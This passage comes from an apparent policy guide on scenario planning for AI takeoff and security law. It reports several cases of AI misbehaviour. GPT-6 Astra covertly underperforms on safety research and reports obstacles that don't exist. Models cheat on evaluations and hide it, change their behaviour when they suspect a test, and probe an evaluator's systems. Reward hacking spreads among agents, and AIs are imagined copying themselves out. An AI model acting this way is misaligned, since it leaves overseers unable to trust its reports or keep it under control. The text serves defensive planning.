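The official can use this by writing rules that work against many paths. Suppose a model takes up 5,000 gigabytes, and the law limits a company's most secure servers to sending out 50 gigabytes a day. Copying the whole model over the network would take at least 100 days, however clever the agent was, unless it found a way to compress the model or turn off the limit. The rule wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so she would still need the two-person rule.

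A runaway makes prediction harder because each generation of AI builds the next. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the builder's problem, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named Vingean reflection in 2015. An agent has to trust that its future self will use its intelligence to pursue the same goals, without being able to predict what that self will do. In the simple mathematical models researchers have studied, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent. Agents that trust their future selves without any reason may put a task off forever, since they can always do it later. These results cover only limited kinds of agents. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also describes drift in which a system never rewrites its goals, but its true performance falls because it improves itself against an imperfect measure. So even if the first AI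 in a scenario is safe, planners shouldn't assume that the fifth generation will be.

### Extrapolating from today's models

Developers don't read an AI's goals off its code. As Kokotajlo and colleagues put it, they have to do something like psychology, observing what a model does and guessing what it will do in new situations. Such guesses can be badly wrong, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An analyst who stays close to the present therefore takes a risk in expecting the next agents to behave much like today's.

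In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on some safety research without telling them. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings, describes how the company then tested the model. Researchers gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

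An analyst who extrapolated from Sol would have missed the problem. Testing Astra early in its reinforcement learning would not have revealed it either, because the gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during that stage.

The cause seems to have been misplaced caution more than a plan to undermine safety research. Leaving out the tasks that Astra openly refused reduced the gap only to 5 points, but leaving out every task on which its written reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75 points. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI researcher who found that telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence of strategic sabotage, though it couldn't exclude motives that the model never wrote down. *AI 2027* had predicted that an AI would sabotage safety research,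 but in that scenario it did so to protect its own goals. So a detailed scenario came closer than extrapolation to what happened, though it seems to have got the motive wrong.

Other traits have changed direction from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the next version's release partly because it was worse at staying within users' limits, although it was better at complex tasks.

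Capability doesn't seem to predict this sort of behaviour well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 tests each. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, and the stronger models were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones. AISI thinks training matters more. It warns that its monitor may have missed some cases, so a model that hid its cheating well would look more honest than it was. Even so, the official shouldn't assume that a more capable model will behave either better or worse.

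Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone may be testing it, makes extrapolation harder still. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 960 of them. If those 960 provide no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, the testers have only 40 useful results. At 95% confidence, 40 clean results can rule out only a misbehaviour rate above about 7%, whereas 1,000 could have ruled out anything above about 0.3%.

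Even 40 may be too many, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. According to Kumari, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Some trends continue as an extrapolator would expect. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. But the pace can surprise specialists. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. An official who extrapolates should therefore do it one trait at a time, and probably no further than the next model or two.

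### Which goals are possible

Logically, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis in 2012. An AI that could run a company might want to cure diseases, please its owner or make as many paperclips as possible. Planners therefore can't rule out a harmful goal on the grounds that a clever AI would know better, though the thesis doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely.

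Some people think there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover and obey. If they are right, a superintelligence with terrible goals is impossible, even though nobody can see a contradiction in the idea. But discovering a moral truth may not lead a mind to obey it. People can follow an argument for giving away most of their money, find no fault in it and still keep the money. Perhaps a superintelligence would be different, but the official would be taking a large risk if she relied on that. Some goals do seem too complicated for a simple mind to have, but this rules out few of the goals that a highly capable agent might have.

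Instrumental convergence narrows the possibilities more usefully. Agents with very different final goals may want some of the same things along the way, such as money, computing power, knowledge and not being switched off. In Arbital's example, engineers examining a huge alien machine could recognise a cable that carried electricity efficiently, even without knowing the machine's purpose. Similarly, if the official lists 50 goals that an AI might have, and more computing power would help with 40 of them, she can prepare for an AI that wants computing power without knowing which of the 40 it has.

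This argument is strongest for goals that are ambitious and open-ended. An AI whose only goal is to finish a report by five o'clock would gain little from a second data centre. But an agent with a limited goal can still do things it shouldn't. In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model, which probably had no goal beyond completing the task, kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own evaluation systems.

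Agents with the same subgoals may also use different strategies. An AI that wants influence might escape from its company or, like Agent-4, stay there. An agent may also have principles that limit what it will do for its goals, as an honest person may want money and still refuse to steal it. Some faults have little to do with gathering power, such as Astra's failure to do enough, which a planner who looked only for power-seeking would probably have missed. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to include a power-seeking agent in a set of scenarios, but it doesn't justify leaving out other kinds of agents.

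What AI systems learn in training matters more than the full range of goals they could have. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that AI systems trained like today's could learn to deceive people for higher rewards and to pursue unwanted goals that carry over to new situations. This argument is about the mechanisms of training, which people can foresee.

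### Behaviour that appears only in groups

Shah and colleagues defer the new dangers of superintelligence because nobody yet knows what else it could do, but a planner can also fail to foresee how existing models will behave. She may understand each model well and still be wrong about what happens when many of them work together. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

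Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

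When the agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence added to their instructions, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated once it was removed from theirs. So careless wording caused the first-round cheating, and the analyst might have foreseen it by testing the instructions on a single agent.

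When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat was only partly effective. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Seeing the code may have shown them how to cheat, even when it was marked as rejected.

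Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no agent's work was labelled. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. This share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share down to 12%.

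Small differences between agents can have large effects when behaviour spreads this way. Suppose each cheat leads, on average, to 0.8 more. One cheat then leads to an average total of five, including the first, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. If the figure is 0.95, the total is 20. If it is above 1, the cheating can keep spreading until there are no new agents to reach. Testing agents one at a time might not detect the difference between 0.8 and 0.95.

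Cheating was rare or absent in some large groups of agents. When Vaid put agents in teams of 256 with an empty record and no cheater, 2 of 159 cheated. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. Models also differed greatly. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming, so we don't yet know how often such cheating would happen in a real company.

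From these experiments, the official can foresee that one agent's way around a security rule might spread to others through a shared record. She would have had much less evidence for this before November 2026. Her law could require companies to test agents in groups, with one agent instructed to break a rule. It could also require that honest agents have a way to get a bad approval reversed. A warning cut cheating to 20% when the record didn't label the cheat, but the rate was still 82% after the same warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

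### How AI 2027 chose its AI's goals

The *AI 2027* team had to give its fictional AI particular goals, although nobody knew what goals a real one would have. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, began with a description of how the company trains Agent-3, the model before Agent-4, and then listed six kinds of goals that this training might produce. Three members of the team estimated how likely each was to play a prominent part in Agent-3's behaviour:

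| What the AI might pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals its developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers really meant | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| High scores in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with high scores, including power and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as ideas from science fiction or its own moral reasoning | 50% | 90% | 50% |

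The columns add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals. It might weigh them against each other or follow different goals in different situations. All three forecasters gave the second possibility at least an 80% chance. Kokotajlo compares it to a company that ignores good causes until a disaster strikes nearby, then puts all other work aside to help. Such an agent is hard to test because the situation that changes its behaviour may never come up.

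We can't always tell which of these hypotheses is right from an AI's good behaviour in training. In one experiment, researchers trained a small AI to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the AI went past it to the corner. The goals of getting the cheese and going to the top right had produced the same behaviour throughout training. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to be honest and one whose goal is to get high scores may behave identically as long as honesty earns the highest scores.

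The team chose a future in which Agent-4 wants power and resources for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving that outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He told AXRP that the team assumed misalignment partly because most of its members already expected it, so the story is weak evidence that real AIs would have the goals it depicts. The team's list of possible goals is more useful to a planner, because it shows how far the forecasters disagreed. Kokotajlo's probability that high scores would be a prominent goal was ten times Larsen's, even though the two had spent months working on the same scenario.

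The word "goals" may be too narrow. In the discussion under *What goals will AIs have?*, a forum version of the list, the poster wondered whether "traits", "principles" or "virtues" would have been better. The official can't describe Astra very well by naming something it wanted, because it seems to have had a scruple and to have handled it dishonestly.

If Lifland tried to forecast an AI's goals now, he would probably start with a specific training method and ask which goals it could plausibly produce. He would then ask how far developers could narrow these down by changing the training data or catching bad behaviour. He thinks a computer could simulate this process step by step, but doubts that the results would be useful until someone can estimate how much each measure changes an AI's goals. For now, this approach is a good way to list possible goals but not to estimate their probabilities.

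### Choosing classes of agents

Instead of writing one story about one AI, the official could choose a few classes of agents, defined by what they can do and what they pursue. For capability, she might ask only whether an agent can get past the people and programs that watch it. For goals, she can merge any that would affect her law in the same way:

| What the agent mostly pursues | What could go wrong | What the law could require |
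|---|---|---|
| Its written rules | It follows a badly worded rule and leaves a model exposed | Checks of how agents interpret security rules |
| High scores | It reports that security is working when it isn't | Inspections that don't rely on the agent's own reports |
| Power or resources | It copies itself out, or turns the company's research to its own ends | Limits on outgoing data, and human approval for changes to training |

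Combining these three kinds of goals with two levels of capability gives six classes. A rule that works against a whole class covers many stories she would never have time to write. The approach also doesn't require her to predict the exact moves of highly capable agents, which she can't know. The AISI results support treating capability and behaviour separately.

Planning for a class of scenarios also makes it harder to leave out strange events, because the planner doesn't have to guess which one will occur or when. Lifland points out that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every time. But over two years, the chance that it happens at least once is 52% if the months are independent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few such events.

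The approach's main weakness is that an agent may not stay in one class. Astra's effort varied with the names and comments in the code, and Vaid's agents changed their behaviour after reading a teammate's work. The official should therefore test each rule against an agent that switches classes. For example, she could assume that the agent follows its written rules in every test but pursues high scores in ordinary use. The rule fails if it relies on testers spotting the problem beforehand.

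She needs a third parameter for whether agents work alone or share their work. That would double the six classes to twelve, so she might consider sharing only in the classes where one agent's trick would help the others. Capability is harder to divide up, because an agent may be very good at finding flaws in software but bad at persuading a guard to open a door. She should judge capability against each safeguard separately.

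She would still need some stories, because "a power-seeking agent more capable than its monitors" is too abstract to show whether the ministry would have the authority to act, or whom it would call first. She can write one story for each class she keeps, then change the agent's method to see whether her law still works. If the law stops an agent that sends itself out over the network but not one that persuades an employee to carry it out on a disk, the law is too specific to one story. She can use the cryptographers' worst-case reasoning here, provided the extra protection takes few resources.

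She also can't assume that agents with good intentions are safe. Kokotajlo imagines an AI whose written rules require it to act in humanity's best interests, and which concludes that people would be better off if many companies had powerful AI instead of just one company. In Kokotajlo's account, training would probably push it towards a more convenient conclusion. But if it didn't, the AI might give a copy of itself to every rival it could reach, and those rivals would have the AI, as the official feared, without having stolen it.

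## Checking the chosen scenarios against events and revising them

By 2030, the official will be able to compare her four scenarios with what happened. She should decide in 2027 how she will judge them, because hindsight can make almost any scenario look either prescient or foolish. She also needs to check them well before 2030, while she can still change the law.

### What to ask of a set of scenarios

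The planner can check whether any of the four chosen scenarios roughly matched what happened. She should write down beforehand what would count as a match, using claims that could turn out to be false, such as "by December 2028, a company reports that AI does most of its research." A claim like "AI becomes much more important" is too vague because it fits nearly any future.

Whether the scenarios led to useful preparation is a separate question from whether they came true, because people may ignore an accurate scenario, and a mostly wrong one can still prompt a good precaution. If companies adopt the two-person rule because of the insider scenario, and no insider steals a model before 2030, the rule may be the only reason the theft didn't happen. She can find out only if companies record the transfers that the rule blocked, so her law should require them to.

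She should also list the most important events of the period and ask whether any scenario included each one, or at least called for the same response. If an event is missing, she needs to find out which step left it out. If the hidden inventor turns up in 2029, her selection rule was too strict. If one developer gets a year ahead while AI research stays slow, she had that future on her list but cut it for lack of space. If the surprise depends on something she never made a parameter, she needs a better list, because no selection rule could have picked a future that wasn't on it.

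### Why one accurate scenario proves little

Suppose a good selection rule produces a set of scenarios that includes a close match to events 60% of the time, and a mediocre rule does so 40% of the time. If the official initially thinks her rule is equally likely to be good or mediocre, one match raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 60%. Five independent matches would raise it to 88%, but she can't collect that many because no one will plan for five takeoffs.

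People also mostly hear about the scenarios that came true. If 50 teams publish one scenario each, and each has an independent 5% chance of a close match, there is a 92% chance that at least one team will seem to have foreseen what happened. A selection rule can also do well just by keeping many scenarios, and an analyst who keeps every logically possible future is certain to have kept the right one. It is fairer to compare a rule's results with random selection. Four futures picked at random from the official's grid of 16 would include the real one a quarter of the time.

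Counting a scenario's correct details is a weaker test than it seems, because the details tend to be right or wrong together. If AI improves faster than the scenario expected, test scores, revenue and investment may all exceed its predictions. Fifteen correct predictions may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

### The record of Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted models that reason step by step and training runs costing $100 million. In 2025, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that anyone who missed the publication date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. Its predicted dates were less reliable. It put the chip export controls too late, and it put expert-level play of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked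 in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022.

*AI 2027* has a more careful record because its authors filled it with numbers they could check. They graded its first predictions in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
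| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| Competitors are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| Personal assistants that use a computer struggle to win users | They did |

The prediction for the coding test was the least accurate. The score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% but reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

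The team estimated that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative than what AI can do. That seems reasonable, but an admirer could quote 84% and a critic 58%, so the official should choose her method before she sees the results.

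If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between its publication and the start of its takeoff become about 32. The takeoff then runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of lasting through 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

These are the authors' own grades, and some of the questions were hard to grade. One reader asked which company was supposed to have the small lead, since different companies were ahead in different areas.

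By November 2026, people were drawing opposite conclusions about the scenario's second year. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR had reported a doubling of speed at Anthropic, and Zvi concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. That is probably too confident. METR's estimates ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, and according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR thought AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, that puts AI's contribution at about 1.8 times, close to the scenario's 1.9, but the bottom of METR's range would be far behind it.

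By contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is far worse at real work than *AI 2027* predicted, and that the gap is growing. At the scenario's pace, by the end of 2026 AI would complete with 80% reliability coding tasks that take people about three working weeks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast refers to tidy test problems and OpenAI's tasks are messier.

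Both sides may be partly right. A researcher can run several agents at once and keep only the good results, so a company could speed up a lot without an agent that she would trust to work alone for three weeks. In that case, the scenario would be roughly right about the pace but wrong about how it came about.

### How the team revised its dates

Events also changed the team's forecasts, moving its expected dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports the April change for one milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

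Much of the change came from METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The team added newer models and switched to an updated version of the measure, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the task length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The other reason was more subjective. Kokotajlo had thought AI would need to handle three-year tasks with 80% reliability before it could replace the engineers, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower this to one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. So a good part of his shift of about a year and a half could come from a new opinion about what the job requires rather than new measurements.

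A forecast can change often and still be sound. A forecaster who knew in January that her April forecast would be earlier should have moved it in January, so nobody should be able to predict how an honest forecast will move. But the official can't rewrite a law every time the median forecast moves, so she needs to know which revisions would change her decision. If the law takes 18 months to pass and another year to put into practice, moving a date from mid-2028 to late 2029 matters a great deal, but moving it from 2040 to 2042 doesn't.

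### How other forecasters have done

Forecasters who don't write scenarios have also made large mistakes, in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 existential-risk tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In a 2025 survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, forecasters expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. Moving every date earlier to correct for past errors would have improved the mathematics and revenue forecasts but made the coding forecast worse.

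Simple scores are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the events were to predict. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. It would be a poor record for predictions of near-certain events but an excellent one for bold predictions that few others made.

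Unresolved predictions can also make a success rate misleading. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions in the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027. Of the eight predictions, three are on track, one is clearly wrong (that open models would fade), two are open and two are too early to grade. Counting only the four graded predictions gives a 75% success rate, but this leaves out half of the predictions, including those about how the scenario ends, which matter most to a planner.

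Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check whether its probabilities are accurate. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will get 14 or fewer right out of 20 about one time in five. So the official would need far more than 20 questions to distinguish her from a forecaster who is right only 70% of the time, and few of the questions so far have been about takeoff itself.

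### When a trend changes slope

Extrapolation can also fail when the trend changes. METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an update found that for recent models it doubled every three and a half months. Over two years, the length grows by a factor of about 11 at the old rate and about 116 at the new one.

A larger break appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In METR's analysis of 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s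 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

The change in rate makes a big difference to a forecast. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Such a model could arrive before or after the official's deadline of June 2027, depending on which rate she assumes.

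She shouldn't simply extend the steeper line. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out within about a year. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The old line therefore averages a steep fall and a long plateau. The pace in 2026 is only about twice as fast as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

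gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the plateau and what followed. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. OpenAI's own account is similar. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. If this is right, part of the fall is a one-off.

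The break also doesn't contradict the assumption by Shah and colleagues that progress is continuous relative to inputs, because METR's figure measures loss against calendar time. If a company saved up three years of improvements and put them all into one model, its progress would look sudden over time but might still be smooth relative to inputs. Showing a conflict would require comparing each model's loss with the computing power and research behind it, and finding a jump that those inputs don't explain.

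The break is still a problem for anyone who relies on continuity for warning. If inputs can pile up for two years and then arrive within a few months, a ministry that checks once a year may see nothing unusual at one check and miss most of the rise before the next.

Loss also leaves out a lot of what makes AI capable. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and explained that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability.

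The opposite happened in 2026, when the loss fell suddenly but, Techkoll reports, METR's and Epoch AI's capability indices showed no matching break. On 5 December, METR tentatively suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra text to work through a problem, and that improvements in this skill can raise test scores while barely changing the loss. An official should follow both measures, because the loss alone would not have shown her the rise of reasoning models, and the indices alone would not have shown her anything unusual in early 2026. She should put a faster and a slower trend into different scenarios.

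### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is something a planner watches to learn which scenario she may be in, and a trigger is the signpost value at which she has agreed to reconsider her plans. Besides the automation of more than half of AI research, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume long timelines.

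The evidence suggests that AI can't yet complete such projects reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 13% to 35% on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If it kept rising at that pace, it would pass 50% in about March 2027, though OpenAI's staff may also be changing which tasks they hand over. A two-week project is at least ten times as long as these tasks. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

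The official would have to decide what "completing" a project means. A March 2026 post in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests, so an agent could meet the trigger on a test well before a company would accept its work.

Whether AI has automated half of AI research depends even more on the definition. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, says agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. If each researcher also works one eight-hour day, agents do about 85% of the hours, and by that measure OpenAI passed the trigger some time ago. But OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so if the trigger is based on ideas,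 OpenAI probably hasn't reached it.

An official who wrote "more than half of AI research" into a law would invite disputes with every company it covers. She could choose a narrower trigger, such as agents completing half of all forty-hour research tasks without help, in tests run by an outside group. Even this trigger may not stay usable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Companies might also adjust their work to stay just below any threshold that costs them money, which is one of Kaplan's concerns about a limit based on loss.

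Using several signals helps, but a planner has to decide how to combine them. Suppose each of two independent signals has a 20% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If she acts when either one goes off, she misses only 4% of real dangers but has a 36% chance of a false alarm. If she waits for both, she misses 36% of real dangers but has only a 4% chance of a false alarm. She could sensibly ask companies for more information after one signal and impose expensive security only after both.

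Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, and the AI Futures Project tentatively plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. The official can also review her signposts quarterly, but parliament acts far more slowly, so she should get the stricter rules passed in 2027, with a clause that brings them into force when the trigger is met.

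### Testing the law inside a story

She can find other faults through scenario scrutiny, which the AI Futures Project recommended in October 2025 and later used for *AI 2040*. The writer has to describe what each person does next, which makes it harder to rely on vague phrases such as "robust oversight".

Suppose the draft law requires strict security once AI does "most" of a company's research. She tests it against the runaway scenario, in which a company's agents are doing nearly all the experiments in February 2028. The company's lawyers argue that people still choose the ideas, so the rule doesn't apply yet. The ministry disagrees, but it has nobody who can inspect the company's records and can't hire anyone until July, two months after a thief copies the model.

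She now knows that the law needs a definition of "most", that the ministry needs inspectors before 2028, and that strict security should apply while any dispute continues. She then tests the revised law against the slower takeoff scenario, where companies might pass the threshold years before their models are dangerous and the law could burden them for little benefit.

The method depends on the writer criticizing her own idea harshly. She could save the first draft by having the police stop the thief at the airport, so she should ask a colleague who dislikes the law to write what happens after February. A story in which the law succeeds is weaker evidence than one in which it fails for a believable reason, because she can always invent a lucky path to success. She should repeat the test whenever a signpost changes, starting from the world as it is then instead of from 2026.

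### Whether writing scenarios improves judgement

Experiments outside AI have found both benefits and dangers in using scenarios. In studies Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, working with scenarios led MBA students to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. In field experiments Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published in 2015, freight transport experts thought better or worse of an investment depending on how it fared in the scenario they had just used. After working through several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options. An official who reads only the runaway scenario may come to favor strict security too much, and reading all four scenarios could correct for that.

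More worryingly, Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that after experts considered detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, they thought many of them more likely. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this.

These experiments measured people's judgements soon after the exercise, so they can't show whether scenario planners make better decisions years later. But the official can easily guard against the error Tetlock found. Before she starts on the stories, she writes down a probability for each future, plus one for "none of these". After finishing them, she does this again without looking at the first list. If the new figures add up to, say, 130%, or "none of these" has shrunk although she has learned nothing new, the stories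 have probably persuaded her more than they should.
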